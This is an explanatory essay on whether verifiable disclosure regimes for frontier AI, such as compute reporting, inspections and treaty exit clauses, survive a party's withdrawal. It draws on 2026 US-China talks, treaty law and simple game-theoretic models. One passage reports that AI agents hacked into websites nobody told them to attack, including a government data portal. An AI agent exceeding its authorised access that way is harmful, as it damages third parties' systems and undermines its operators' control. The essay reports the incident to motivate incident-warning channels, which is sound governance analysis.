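# Can verifiable disclosure regimes for frontier AI survive a party's withdrawal?

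## What a verifiable disclosure regime for frontier AI is

A verifiable disclosure regime for frontier AI is a set of shared rules under which AI developers, or the states that host them, report facts about their most capable models and let others check the reports. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. The rules may be set out in a treaty, statute, contract or joint statement. The regime is verifiable if someone other than the reporting party can gather evidence on whether a report is true and complete. Most of that evidence is held in the reporting party's buildings and computers or known by its staff, so the regime depends on cooperation that the party can later withdraw.

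A current AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or more adjustable numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so developers guard them. A training run is the computation that sets the weights. Computers feed the model examples, measure how far its output is from the target, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Further runs can refine the same model.

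Compute is the amount of calculation used to make a model, counted in arithmetic operations (abbreviated FLOP). An evaluation tests what the model can do (such as find security holes in software), how it behaves, or how well its safeguards prevent misuse. A better training method can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations, so two models made with equal compute can perform differently in evaluations.

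Much of the discussion of checking such facts starts with compute. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, explains why. The board is a panel of independent scientists whose views are not necessarily the UN's. Many properties of frontier models are hard to verify, even for the people who built them, because the techniques for reading a model's inner workings are still inadequate. Compute is easier to verify because it requires physical chips in large buildings, it can be measured, and few companies have enough of it. A single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The board also lists other things that outsiders could check, including where the computers are, what data went into training, and whether a developer followed its declared safety procedures.

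### One statement, and what can be built on it

A developer who announces that a training run used fewer than 10^26 operations has made a disclosure, but outsiders have only the developer's word for it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board states that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside checks.

To verify a disclosure, outsiders need something they can count. The number of operations in a run equals the number of chips, times the operations each chip completes per second, times the length of the run in seconds. Suppose the developer used 30,000 chips, each able to complete at most 10^15 operations per second. Even at full speed, those chips would need about 39 days to reach 10^26 operations. If outsiders can establish that there were 30,000 chips and that the run lasted 30 days, then the statement that the run used fewer than 10^26 operations is true, whatever the chips computed.

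Real runs keep chips well below their maximum, because the chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% of the maximum, the same 30,000 chips would take about 96 days. So a run of 60 days falls in a range where counting chips and days settles nothing: it could have used 6 × 10^25 operations or 1.5 × 10^26. To decide, the checker needs the developer's own logs or some measuring device on the hardware, and both require more access than a count of chips does. (It also follows that a developer far below the line can prove its case much more cheaply than one just under it.)

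All of this concerns one declared run. The developer might have carried out a second run at another site, or continued training from the same weights and called that a separate run. The board points out that developers can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction to get around checks that depend on location or on tracing chip shipments. Verifying that no undeclared run exists is a much bigger job than verifying the number for a known one by measurement, because it means accounting for chips that were not used in the declared run, including chips well outside the developer's own facilities.

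The developer's statement does not by itself restrict anyone. A limit would be a further rule, for instance that no run may exceed 10^26 operations without permission. Suppose the run actually used 3 × 10^26 operations. Under a disclosure rule alone, only the false report is a breach, but under a limit the run is also a breach, which the false report hides. Developers have some reasons to misreport even without a limit, mostly commercial secrecy, and a limit adds a very direct one. Checks that are good enough for a disclosure rule may therefore be too weak for a limit on the same quantity.

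Enforcement means penalizing a violator, for example with a fine, a ban, or the loss of chips or a membership benefit. The penalty can be for breaching a limit or only for failing to report truthfully. If a regime has no enforcement, a developer whose false statement is exposed loses credibility, and the other parties decide for themselves how to respond.

One scheme in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief combines several of these functions. The developer would disclose a highly capable model before training it, by notifying its government or a designated international body. Companies that rent out large-scale computing would confirm the notification before granting access, which verifies that a notice exists but not that everything in it is accurate. Authorities could then restrict access to certified developers from participating countries, which would add an enforcement tool and something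 close to a limit. The board calls this approach technically feasible, setting the politics aside. Experts agree far less about whether verification that works between rival states could be built into the chips themselves. Their estimates in the brief range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

The board names three purposes for verification: detecting violations, deterring them, and building confidence by letting parties demonstrate that they comply. A developer that stayed under 10^26 operations gains nothing from its honesty if rivals assume it is lying, so an honest party may want inspection more than its rivals do.

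### Who promises, and who gets to see

Regimes differ in who the parties are. When states are the parties, each government makes promises to the others and must then get its own companies to keep them. Companies can also make arrangements among themselves or with a government. The White House Accord of September 2026 is between companies and a government. The signatory companies have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian news report.

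Regimes also differ in who receives the information. If the developer in the example publishes its figure, anyone can compare it with satellite pictures, chip sales or the recollections of former employees, and the figure stays public whatever the developer does later. But a developer will publish only what it is willing to let competitors and thieves read. A members-only regime can include more detail, but a member can stop receiving information as soon as it or the member supplying the information withdraws.

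The third option is a trusted intermediary, such as an inspectorate, an audit firm or an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor working inside the company). The intermediary could read the full logs of the run and tell everyone else only that the total was below 10^26. It might still hold the records after a party leaves, if the rules allow it. Finding an intermediary that all sides trust is difficult. Where none exists, the UN Scientific Advisory Board finds self-reporting hardware more appealing, and also raises the possibility of neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard jointly.

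These choices combine fairly freely. For example, states could send data to an international agency under a treaty, or a government could require companies to publish. The damage a withdrawal does depends on who made the promise and who examines the disclosures. A company that leaves a voluntary arrangement may still be under its government's legal power, while a state that leaves a treaty may have no such authority above it.

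### Why states might want disclosure without limits

The most concrete reason for rival states to exchange information about AI, even while each remains free to build whatever it wants, is the risk of accidents. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks online on their own, can break into systems that nobody told them to attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche as saying that if such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A prompt warning could keep a malfunction from turning into a confrontation, and neither side would have to train a smaller model to give one.

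But a government that *had* ordered the intrusion would send the same message, so the receiving side needs some reason to believe it, such as the agent's logs or a record of honest warnings. Reciprocity helps, since each government can expect to need the other's trust next time. But reciprocity seems unlikely to be enough in a serious crisis, so some verification is useful even in a bare warning system.

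A second motive is to learn about the rival. Former US officials argue that talks on AI safety give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). But Beijing can read this argument too. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which even basic facts such as the location or size of a computing site may reveal strategically sensitive information. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A Chinese developer that disclosed where it trained its models would therefore show Washington which gap in its export controls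 to close next.

The US and Chinese governments also share adversaries. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that at the Beijing summit in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Neither state has to slow its AI development to share defences against criminals or terrorists.

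Disclosure may be what remains once limits are ruled out. Bessent said in the same May interview that keeping the US lead over China was "of utmost importance". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told reporters before the November summit that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The Straits Times, which carried that remark, also reported his view that Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for Trump to approve talks.

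### What existed between states in early December 2026

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September, within their existing trade consultations, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson announced on 24 September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). At the Trump-Xi summit in Washington that week, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue, on the "risks and benefits" of the technology, and to create a bilateral warning channel for AI incidents. (American documents call AI "super intelligence", or SI, because the Trump administration does.) In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

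If the text does not define an incident, neither government can show that the other broke a rule by staying silent after one. By 16 November the channel was not yet working, and the two sides still communicated mostly through direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters reporting relayed in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This was a plan, and it concerned testing methods rather than test results. A government can explain how to check a model for dangerous abilities without revealing how any of its own country's models performed.

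Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details of what these would be or when they would be negotiated (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Bessent said on television the same day that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, but VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contains that agreement. The Chinese side's wording was looser. Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency's account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Volny observed in a Czech report, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, that the Chinese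 foreign ministry mentioned no specific restrictions on military systems, and that neither government had published rules or a way of checking them. More than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

If Bessent's account is accurate, the Shenzhen understanding sets a limit but doesn't require disclosure. The incident channel is only a promise of disclosure, and neither arrangement includes verification. The public accounts from September to early December describe talks and a channel, but no inspections and no duty on either state to report a training run. If the developer in the earlier example were Chinese or American, nothing in these arrangements would oblige its government to give the other side the 10^26 figure or help verify it.

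China and the United States had scheduled the next session of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from 聯合新聞網, but it is unclear whether it took place. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, Britain takes over the G20 presidency in December and hopes to secure an international AI safety "pact" at the leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027, but few people know what form it would take.

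Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Their governments' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). The expiry also matters for AI because the two governments have so far held their AI talks through the trade consultations, under the same two officials, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. A dispute over tariffs or rare earths could therefore interrupt the AI talks even if neither side had any complaint about AI.

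## Forms of exit, withdrawal clauses and notice periods

Many ways of leaving a disclosure regime involve no formal withdrawal, and they differ a lot in what the other parties find out. For example, if the AI talks between Washington and Beijing lapsed along with the trade truce, the two governments would just not schedule another meeting, and neither would have sent a withdrawal letter or broken a promise.

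In a hypothetical treaty, five states promise to report every training run above 10^26 operations before it starts and to let inspectors read the logs at their declared data centres. The treaty lasts ten years, and the members can extend it.

### Six ways to stop cooperating

Withdrawal is an open, formal end to membership. For example, one of the five states might notify the others by letter, and inspectors would leave its data centres permanently when the treaty's notice period ended. In a suspension, a state remains a member but openly refuses to perform some or all of its duties. It might bar inspectors until the others lift a ban on chip exports, but keep its seat at meetings and, unless the treaty provides otherwise, still receive the others' reports.

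A regime can end without any party withdrawing if it expires and is not renewed. For example, the five states might fail to agree in the tenth year on whether to lower the threshold. If nobody signs an extension, every duty ends on the same day.

Covert violation means secretly breaking the rules while claiming to keep them. For example, a state might report that a training run used 2 × 10^26 operations when it used 10^27, and hand over logs edited to match. Hollowing out is harder to pinpoint, because the state keeps its formal commitment but reduces the access or information that gives it value. Inspectors who used to read hourly logs might instead get monthly summaries six weeks late, and the state might offer a plausible security argument for each change.

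Refusal to join can create some of the same problems as withdrawal, although it is not an exit in the ordinary sense. If a sixth state buys chips but never signs the treaty, the members know as little about its training runs as they would if it had withdrawn, and developers in member states can rent its data centres.

One state can go through several forms of exit in turn. North Korea first announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in March 1993, after being caught doing undeclared plutonium work, as Ford recounts in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*.

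### Why an open exit can tell the others more

If a state withdraws, the blank it leaves on the five states' shared list does less damage than a false number that the others act on. Suppose that the largest run on the list used 3 × 10^26 operations, and that one member is secretly completing a run of 10^27. The other four wrongly conclude from the list that everyone is roughly level, and set their budgets and security measures accordingly. If that member had withdrawn instead, the four would know that they lacked information about its runs, and could point satellites at its data centres, question chip sellers or assume the worst.

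One argument for letting states leave a treaty is that exit clauses encourage parties to deal openly with changed circumstances, when they might otherwise stay in and cheat (Helfer 2012, *Terminating Treaties*).

If inspectors have a good chance of catching a cheat, the other parties may be better off with a party that stays and cheats than with one that withdraws openly. Inspectors still have access to the cheat's buildings, and they can check its false report against chip counts and electricity use. Peh and Park, in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, defend the NPT on these grounds, because its monitoring exposed North Korea's violations and legitimised a global response, even though it could not stop the country from leaving. The others learn more from an open exit mainly when detection is poor.

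A withdrawal letter can also be a bluff. Helfer describes how the United States used exit and threats of exit to press the International Labour Organization and UNESCO to change their behaviour in the 1970s and 1980s, and later rejoined both. A state can revoke its notice any time before it takes effect, so when the other parties receive the letter, they learn that something is wrong but can't be sure the state will leave.

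### What it would mean to survive

People who ask whether a regime survived a departure may mean its rules, its information or its usefulness, and some of these can survive when others do not.

A disclosure regime legally survives a withdrawal if its rules still bind the remaining parties. When one state leaves a multilateral treaty, the treaty normally stays in force for the others, with exceptions such as treaties that lapse when membership falls below a stated number. A treaty between two parties ends when either withdraws, so a US-China disclosure treaty would not legally survive either country's withdrawal.

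A regime passes the information test if the remaining parties still receive verified information about one another. A treaty can stay in force and fail this test. For example, if the departing state paid for most of the inspectorate or supplied its satellite pictures, the remaining parties may go on exchanging reports that they no longer have the means to check.

The purpose test is whether the information still does what the parties wanted it for. Suppose five states signed a treaty to get early warning of any run above 10^27 operations, and the state with the most chips then withdraws. The four remaining states own 20,000 chips each. If each chip can do 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% of that rate, each of these states could complete about 7 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. The state that withdrew owns 500,000 such chips and could complete 1.7 × 10^27 operations in the same time.

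The treaty still binds the other four states, and inspectors still visit them and confirm every report, so the regime passes the legal and information tests. But it fails the purpose test. Even if the four pooled all their chips, they would reach only 2.8 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, and the one state that could soon make the training run they worry about is outside the treaty. The four states' reports are accurate but give no warning of that run.

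Whether a regime has survived depends on its purpose, so the answer might be different if the four states had wanted something else from the treaty. If the treaty was meant to stop criminals from renting large amounts of computing power on members' territory, verified records from four states would still be useful.

### What treaty law asks of a leaver

Most of the law on leaving treaties comes from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty about treaties that entered into force in 1980. It covers written agreements between states. It does not apply to the White House Accord, which companies signed, or to the Shenzhen understanding on military AI as long as nobody has written that down. (The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it. It accepts much of the content as customary law, though lawyers disagree about how far that goes.)

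A state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty allows, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Helfer explains that a state which tries to leave without meeting the treaty's conditions remains a party, and may be in breach if it stops performing its duties.

When a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to withdraw only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. The drafters disagreed about which treaties imply such a right. Humphrey Waldock, who reported on the question for the UN's International Law Commission, listed treaties for technical and scientific cooperation among those a state may leave, and disarmament treaties among those that bind indefinitely. A disclosure treaty for AI could plausibly go on either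 list, so leaving out a withdrawal clause would risk a dispute over whether a party may leave.

The Convention also contains a presumption against partial exit, which Helfer (2010) discusses in *Exiting Custom*. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state must withdraw from the whole treaty or remain bound by all of it, so it cannot lawfully withdraw from inspections alone and keep receiving incident warnings. The rule is sensible, but it may make hollowing out more attractive to a state that only wants to end inspections.

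A state's duties continue in full during the notice period. Once the exit takes effect, Article 70 releases the state from further performance but leaves in place the rights and obligations that arose earlier. If a state filed a false report in the third year and left in the fifth, the others could still hold it responsible for the report, but they could not make it admit investigators.

Negotiators can make obligations last longer than this after withdrawal. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws (Huikuri 2023). An AI treaty could similarly require a former member to preserve the logs of runs it had declared, or could let the inspectorate keep its own copies. The second option is much safer because it requires nothing from the former member.

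Covert violation falls under a different rule, Article 60, which defines a material breach as either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a disclosure treaty, a knowingly false report of a training run would surely count. If the treaty has only two parties, the injured one may then suspend or terminate it. If it has more, the others may do so by unanimous agreement, and a specially affected party may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any party except the violator may also suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every party's position; lawyers' usual example is disarmament. A state that invokes a breach must notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, give them three months to object.

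A lawful withdrawal is not a breach, so the remaining parties cannot invoke Article 60 in response. If the state with 500,000 chips leaves by the rules, the other four are still bound. They can use the exit clause themselves or plead a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62. An Article 62 plea is hard to establish. The change must have been unforeseen, which is difficult to argue when the treaty has a withdrawal clause, and it must also remove an essential basis of the parties' consent and radically transform the duties still to be performed.

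### How states write the clause

Arms-control treaties usually allow a state to withdraw only for a grave reason, but the state itself decides whether it has one. ESIL's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* quotes the best-known example, Article X of the NPT. A party may withdraw if it "decides" that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and state what the events are. Bunn and Timerbaev trace the wording to the partial test ban treaty of 1963, whose text the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain agreed in Moscow.

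Because the state itself decides, the clause will not stop a state that is determined to leave, but it does require an explanation. In a disclosure regime, that explanation would be a further disclosure, possibly the state's last, and the other parties could compare it with what the inspectors had seen.

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, drew a random sample of 142 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, most of them between two states, and found an exit clause in 60%. Human rights agreements almost always had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. Helfer, who reports these results, adds that an earlier survey found exit clauses in nearly 90% of treaties registered between 1967 and 1971, so the share depends a good deal on the sample. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, describes a later sample in which 70% of agreements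 had a withdrawal clause. Only 13, about 6%, had no withdrawal clause, no escape clause (which temporarily frees a member from a commitment) and no fixed end.

Koremenos and Nau also found that longer notice periods tended to go with agreements whose parties have strong incentives to defect. The reasoning is that a state gains less from a sudden exit if it must first announce it and then go on complying for a year. Notice periods of six or twelve months are the most common, according to Helfer.

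Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, studied 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely, not less, to sign those with relatively long notice periods, although few agreements had them. One explanation is that a long notice period protects each member against the others' sudden exits. This is only mild evidence that the same would hold for AI agreements, since few environmental treaties require a state to open its most valuable computers to foreign inspectors.

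### Four months or twelve

Two proposed AI treaties have very different notice periods for withdrawal. Both would limit training as well as require reports, but their exit clauses could also be used in a treaty that only requires disclosure.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a notice period of four months. Finke imagines that the NATO members and China have agreed to cap the compute of any training run, and that a state outside the agreement has fewer chips, though not a negligible number. That state then acquires enough chips for a run at the cap and begins to build a data centre for them. The members want to be free of the cap in time to stay ahead.

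The four-month notice period is based on construction times collected by Epoch AI, a research group. The fastest planned build for a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre is 12 months, but the fastest buildout of a frontier facility so far took around four. If an outsider matched that record, a member that gave notice on the day construction began would be free of the agreement when the outsider was ready to train. If the member noticed the construction two months late, it would be free two months after the outsider was ready. Finke adds that the figure depends on construction not getting faster, and on the members having no reliable way to prevent or foresee the outsider's growth.

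Finke places four months at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements from Koremenos and Nau's study, so roughly seven in ten of them give longer notice. (86 is about 60% of 142, so these are presumably the agreements with an exit clause.) Given what Koremenos and Nau found about incentives to defect, four months is surprisingly short for a treaty that members would have strong reasons to abandon. Finke's notice period is short because it mainly protects the leaver, allowing a law-abiding member to respond to an outsider. Finke does not measure how much warning the remaining members need about the one that is leaving, and would drop the withdrawal clause altogether if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

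The other proposal is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The drafters believe that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone. Their treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the reporting threshold in the invented treaty. They describe the text as an illustration and say they are not experts in international law.

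Article XV of the draft lets a state withdraw on "supreme interests" grounds with twelve months' notice to a new international agency. The article keeps most of the NPT's wording but omits the statement of reasons, which seems a loss. During the notice period, the state must help the agency certify that it will be unable to train dangerous systems after it leaves. It must permanently disable its chip-making equipment and every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or remove them from its territory. H100s are Nvidia AI chips, which the draft rates at 990 trillion operations per second each.

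Leaving also does not exempt a state from enforcement. Article XII of the draft permits "protective actions" against any state, member or not, when there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence in violation of the treaty's rules. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, parties should try sanctions and similar measures first.

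### What the notice period buys

The value of notice depends on whether the leaving state already has the chips. A run of 10^26 operations takes 97 days on 30,000 H100s working at 40% of their maximum speed. Suppose one state has no suitable cluster and starts building one on the day it sends its withdrawal letter, while another already owns the 30,000 chips and has been using them for permitted work. The table gives the number of days from the letter to the end of the run, counting four months as 120 days.

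| Leaving state | Four months' notice | Twelve months' notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Builds in 4 months, obeys the rules until notice ends | 217 | 462 |
| Builds in 12 months, obeys the rules until notice ends | 462 | 462 |
| Builds in 4 months, trains as soon as the cluster is ready | 217 | 217 |
| Owns the chips, obeys the rules until notice ends | 217 | 462 |
| Owns the chips, trains from the day of the letter | 97 | 97 |

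The party that has to build gives the others at least 217 days even if it ignores every rule, because construction takes time. If construction takes twelve months, the length of the notice period makes no difference.

If the owner ignores the rules, the other parties have 97 days, whatever notice period the treaty sets, because the training run finishes before even the four-month notice expires. Any further time depends on the owner's willingness to delay the run while it has a working cluster. An owner that does wait can spend the notice period gathering data, writing code and testing on small runs, then start the large run as soon as the period ends.

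With more chips the margin shrinks further. An owner of 100,000 H100s needs 29 days for the same run. Against the draft treaty's much lower limit of 10^24 operations, 30,000 chips are over the line in less than 24 hours. (Sixteen chips, the size above which the draft requires monitoring, would need about five years, which shows why the drafters set that figure so low.)

A state that plans to leave can also lawfully build a cluster first and give notice once it is ready. The notice then adds nothing to the warning that construction gave, and the other members benefit from the construction time only if they noticed the construction and understood its purpose. Under the draft treaty they probably would, because each member must update a register of its clusters every 90 days and announce chip transfers 14 days ahead. Finke's proposal leaves verification to other work.

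Notice still has some value if the leaving state complies until it exits. Inspectors then have four or twelve more months to count its chips and copy its records, and the remaining parties know that no large training run is under way during that time. But they worry more about a state that doesn't comply.

The draft treaty's removal rule would turn an owner back into a builder, and a poorly placed one, because under another article members must by default refuse to sell chips to non-members. It is the only exit rule in either proposal that would lengthen an owner's breakout time (the time from when it stops complying to when it has the model), but the owner itself has to carry out the removal.

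### Would a state keep costly promises on its way out?

States do sometimes wait out a notice period. On 1 June 2017, Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. Huikuri explains that the agreement barred withdrawal for the first three years and required at least twelve months' notice. Trump's government left only once those rules allowed it. But he had also said in the announcement that the country would stop implementing the agreement at once, so his government followed the withdrawal timetable without honouring the agreement's substance. Waiting was also easy because the Paris Agreement lets each country set its own emissions target.

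Other cases are less encouraging. Helfer cites the US withdrawal from a protocol on consular disputes. The government apparently meant it to take effect immediately, although the protocol had no exit clause and the Vienna Convention's default notice period is twelve months. North Korea halted its NPT withdrawal in June 1993, just before it was due to take effect, and completed it in January 2003. Bunn and Timerbaev point out that it gave no new three months' notice in 2003, and so must have been relying on its 1993 letter. An AI treaty could close that gap by stating that a halted notice period starts again from zero.

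None of these states had to destroy anything valuable to leave. The drafters put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 30,000 of them would have cost around $940 million. A large state could bear that loss, but the strategic loss is harder to accept. A state that invokes its supreme interests has probably concluded that it needs more AI capability, perhaps because an outsider is catching up. The removal rule then requires it to give up the machines it is leaving the agreement to use. A state that has simply lost interest in large models might comply readily, but its withdrawal would not be a concern.

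A small state without nuclear weapons may well prefer to hand over its chips if a coalition that includes the United States and China threatens protective action. A threat from the other members to bomb data centres seems much less likely to make the United States or China do the same. Article XII allows members to act but does not oblige them to, so each would have to decide whether to risk war with a nuclear power.

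The legal basis for protective action is also weaker against a state that has left. Members promise not to treat measured protective actions as provocative and not to retaliate, but a former member would presumably consider itself released from that promise. The attackers would have to rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which the agreement's drafters read as covering pre-emptive attacks on AI projects. Many states would dispute that reading.

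Threatening to take all of a withdrawing member's chips has another drawback, even if it deters withdrawal. Helfer warns that exit rules that are too onerous may keep states from agreeing in the first place, or lead to widespread violations when compliance becomes more burdensome than expected. A member that wants a larger model could avoid the penalty by not giving notice and hiding some of its chips. The other members would then lose the warning that an open exit would have given them.

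A treaty could avoid this problem by imposing the demanding duty at the start, when a state still wants something from the treaty. Finke mentions proposals in which the signatories jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt it by withholding them. The goodwill of a departing state would matter much less, since its chips would stop working without the others' keys. But each state would have to accept on joining that its rivals could switch off its data centres, and Finke assumes, to be cautious, that no such system exists. Without one, states are most likely to honour exit duties that demand little of them, such as a final count of chips.

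## Whether one party's exit gives the others reason to leave

When a state leaves a disclosure regime, the remaining members have to decide whether membership is still worthwhile. In the argument that they will all leave, each party discloses because the others do, and the party that left had the information the others most wanted. Those who stay go on exposing their own work but get less in return, so they leave too and the regime collapses.

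All of these premises can be true without the regime collapsing. The remaining parties leave only if staying has become worse than leaving. That depends on how much the lost information was worth compared with the drawbacks of disclosing, and on whether membership has other benefits.

### Five parties and a leader

Suppose five parties send one another a yearly report on their training runs. Preparing and sharing a report costs each party 4, counting staff time and lost secrecy together. The leader's report is worth 6 to each of the other four. A report from any smaller party is worth 1 to each party that reads it. A party that leaves sends nothing and receives nothing, so it ends up at 0. (The units are arbitrary, and only comparisons between totals matter.)

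When every party takes part, a smaller party receives the leader's report and three others, worth 9 in all, and loses 4 by sending its own, for a net gain of 5. After the leader leaves, the smaller party receives reports worth only 3 and still loses 4, for a net loss of 1. It would do better to leave, and so would the other three, even if they have no quarrel with one another and no fear of the leader.

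The result changes if disclosing also benefits a party in ways that don't depend on the other parties' reports. The party might gain public trust, access to a market that admits only developers who disclose, or better knowledge of its own safety problems from having to document them. If this independent benefit is worth 2, staying after the leader's exit yields 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. But if the departed leader can still read the smaller parties' reports and uses them to compete with their developers, raising each party's cost from 4 to 6, staying yields 3 + 2 − 6 = −1 again.

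| Position of a smaller party | Others' reports | Independent benefit | Cost | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader in | 9 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Leader out | 3 | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| Leader out, with an independent benefit | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Leader out but still reading the reports | 3 | 2 | 6 | −1 |

More generally, if *n* smaller parties remain and the independent benefit is *b*, each of them gains (*n* − 1) + *b* − 4. With *b* = 2, four parties gain 1 each, three parties break even, and two parties lose 1 each. So the regime could survive the leader's exit and then collapse a few years later because two smaller parties left. If the leader had stayed, the same two departures would have done little harm, since each remaining smaller party would still have gained 5.

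### Reciprocity as a reason to stay

Parties disclose mostly because others do, but this can keep them in a regime as well as lead them to leave. The standard way to study reciprocity is the Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), a book about how states cooperate, uses a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each player gets 1 point more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in a single game both defect.

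When the same two players meet repeatedly, a defector gains 1 in the first round but loses 1 in each later round if the other player never cooperates again. Defecting then benefits only a player that values each round less than half as much as the one before it. Keohane also cites the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who found that a more forgiving strategy called tit for tat does well in many settings. A player using it cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

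After the leader leaves, the four remaining parties can still play tit for tat with one another, since each has three reports to lose by stopping its own. This protects them against one another's temptation to cheat. It doesn't help if the exchange itself has become a bad deal. At 3 − 4 = −1, all four are worse off disclosing than staying silent, and repeating a losing exchange for fifty years only adds up the losses. (By definition, mutual cooperation beats mutual defection in a Prisoners' Dilemma, so these four are no longer in one.)

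Tit for tat also backfires when the parties can't direct it only at the one that left. Suppose every report goes to everyone, including former members. A party can then punish the leader for leaving only by stopping its own reports, which also punishes the three other parties that stayed. If those three respond by stopping their reports too, the regime ends. If only members receive reports, the four remaining parties can cut off the leader and keep reporting to one another.

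Keohane adds that cooperation is less risky because governments can usually reverse it when they find their partners breaking their word. Disclosure is only partly reversible, because a party can stop sending reports but can't take back the ones the leader has read. Frequent small disclosures are therefore safer than one large yearly report, since a leader that plans to leave can take only a few weeks' worth of the others' secrets before it has to give anything in return.

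### How much was the leader's information worth?

If one state owns most of the chips, the six-to-one ratio in the example is too low for a regime meant to warn of the largest training runs.

The ratio may be too high for a regime that exchanges warnings about accidents. An AI agent that breaks into foreign systems could come from a middling developer, and everyone would then need that developer's report. Suppose that each party's report, including the leader's, is worth 2 to every other party. With everyone in, a smaller party gains 8 − 4 = 4, slightly less than the 5 it gained in the original example. After the leader leaves, it still gains 6 − 4 = 2, even without any independent benefit. The two regimes start out worth about the same to a smaller party, but only the one whose value is concentrated in a single member collapses when that member leaves.

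Assigning equal values probably overvalues the smaller parties, though, because the leader has the most capable models and accidents involving those models are likely to be more serious.

### Who may read the reports

If members publish everything, the leader gains by leaving. It can still read the four smaller parties' reports, worth 4, without giving up 4 to publish its own. Inside the regime it gets 0, or 2 with the independent benefit. The smaller parties also have a reason to stop reporting. While the leader is in, a smaller party that stops reporting but keeps reading gets 9, compared with 5 if it reports.

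Economists have studied this problem in environmental treaties, where nobody can stop a country from enjoying cleaner air that other countries paid for. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, starts from the fact that no third party can enforce these treaties. A treaty must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that each member is better off inside than outside, given how the others would respond to its exit. In both of Barrett's mathematical models, when many countries shared the resource, an agreement could achieve little more than the countries would have achieved without cooperating.

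Barrett (1998) proves in *A Theory of International Co-operation* that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing agreement. The number that counts as small depends on the problem, and ranges from fewer than three countries to at least 200.

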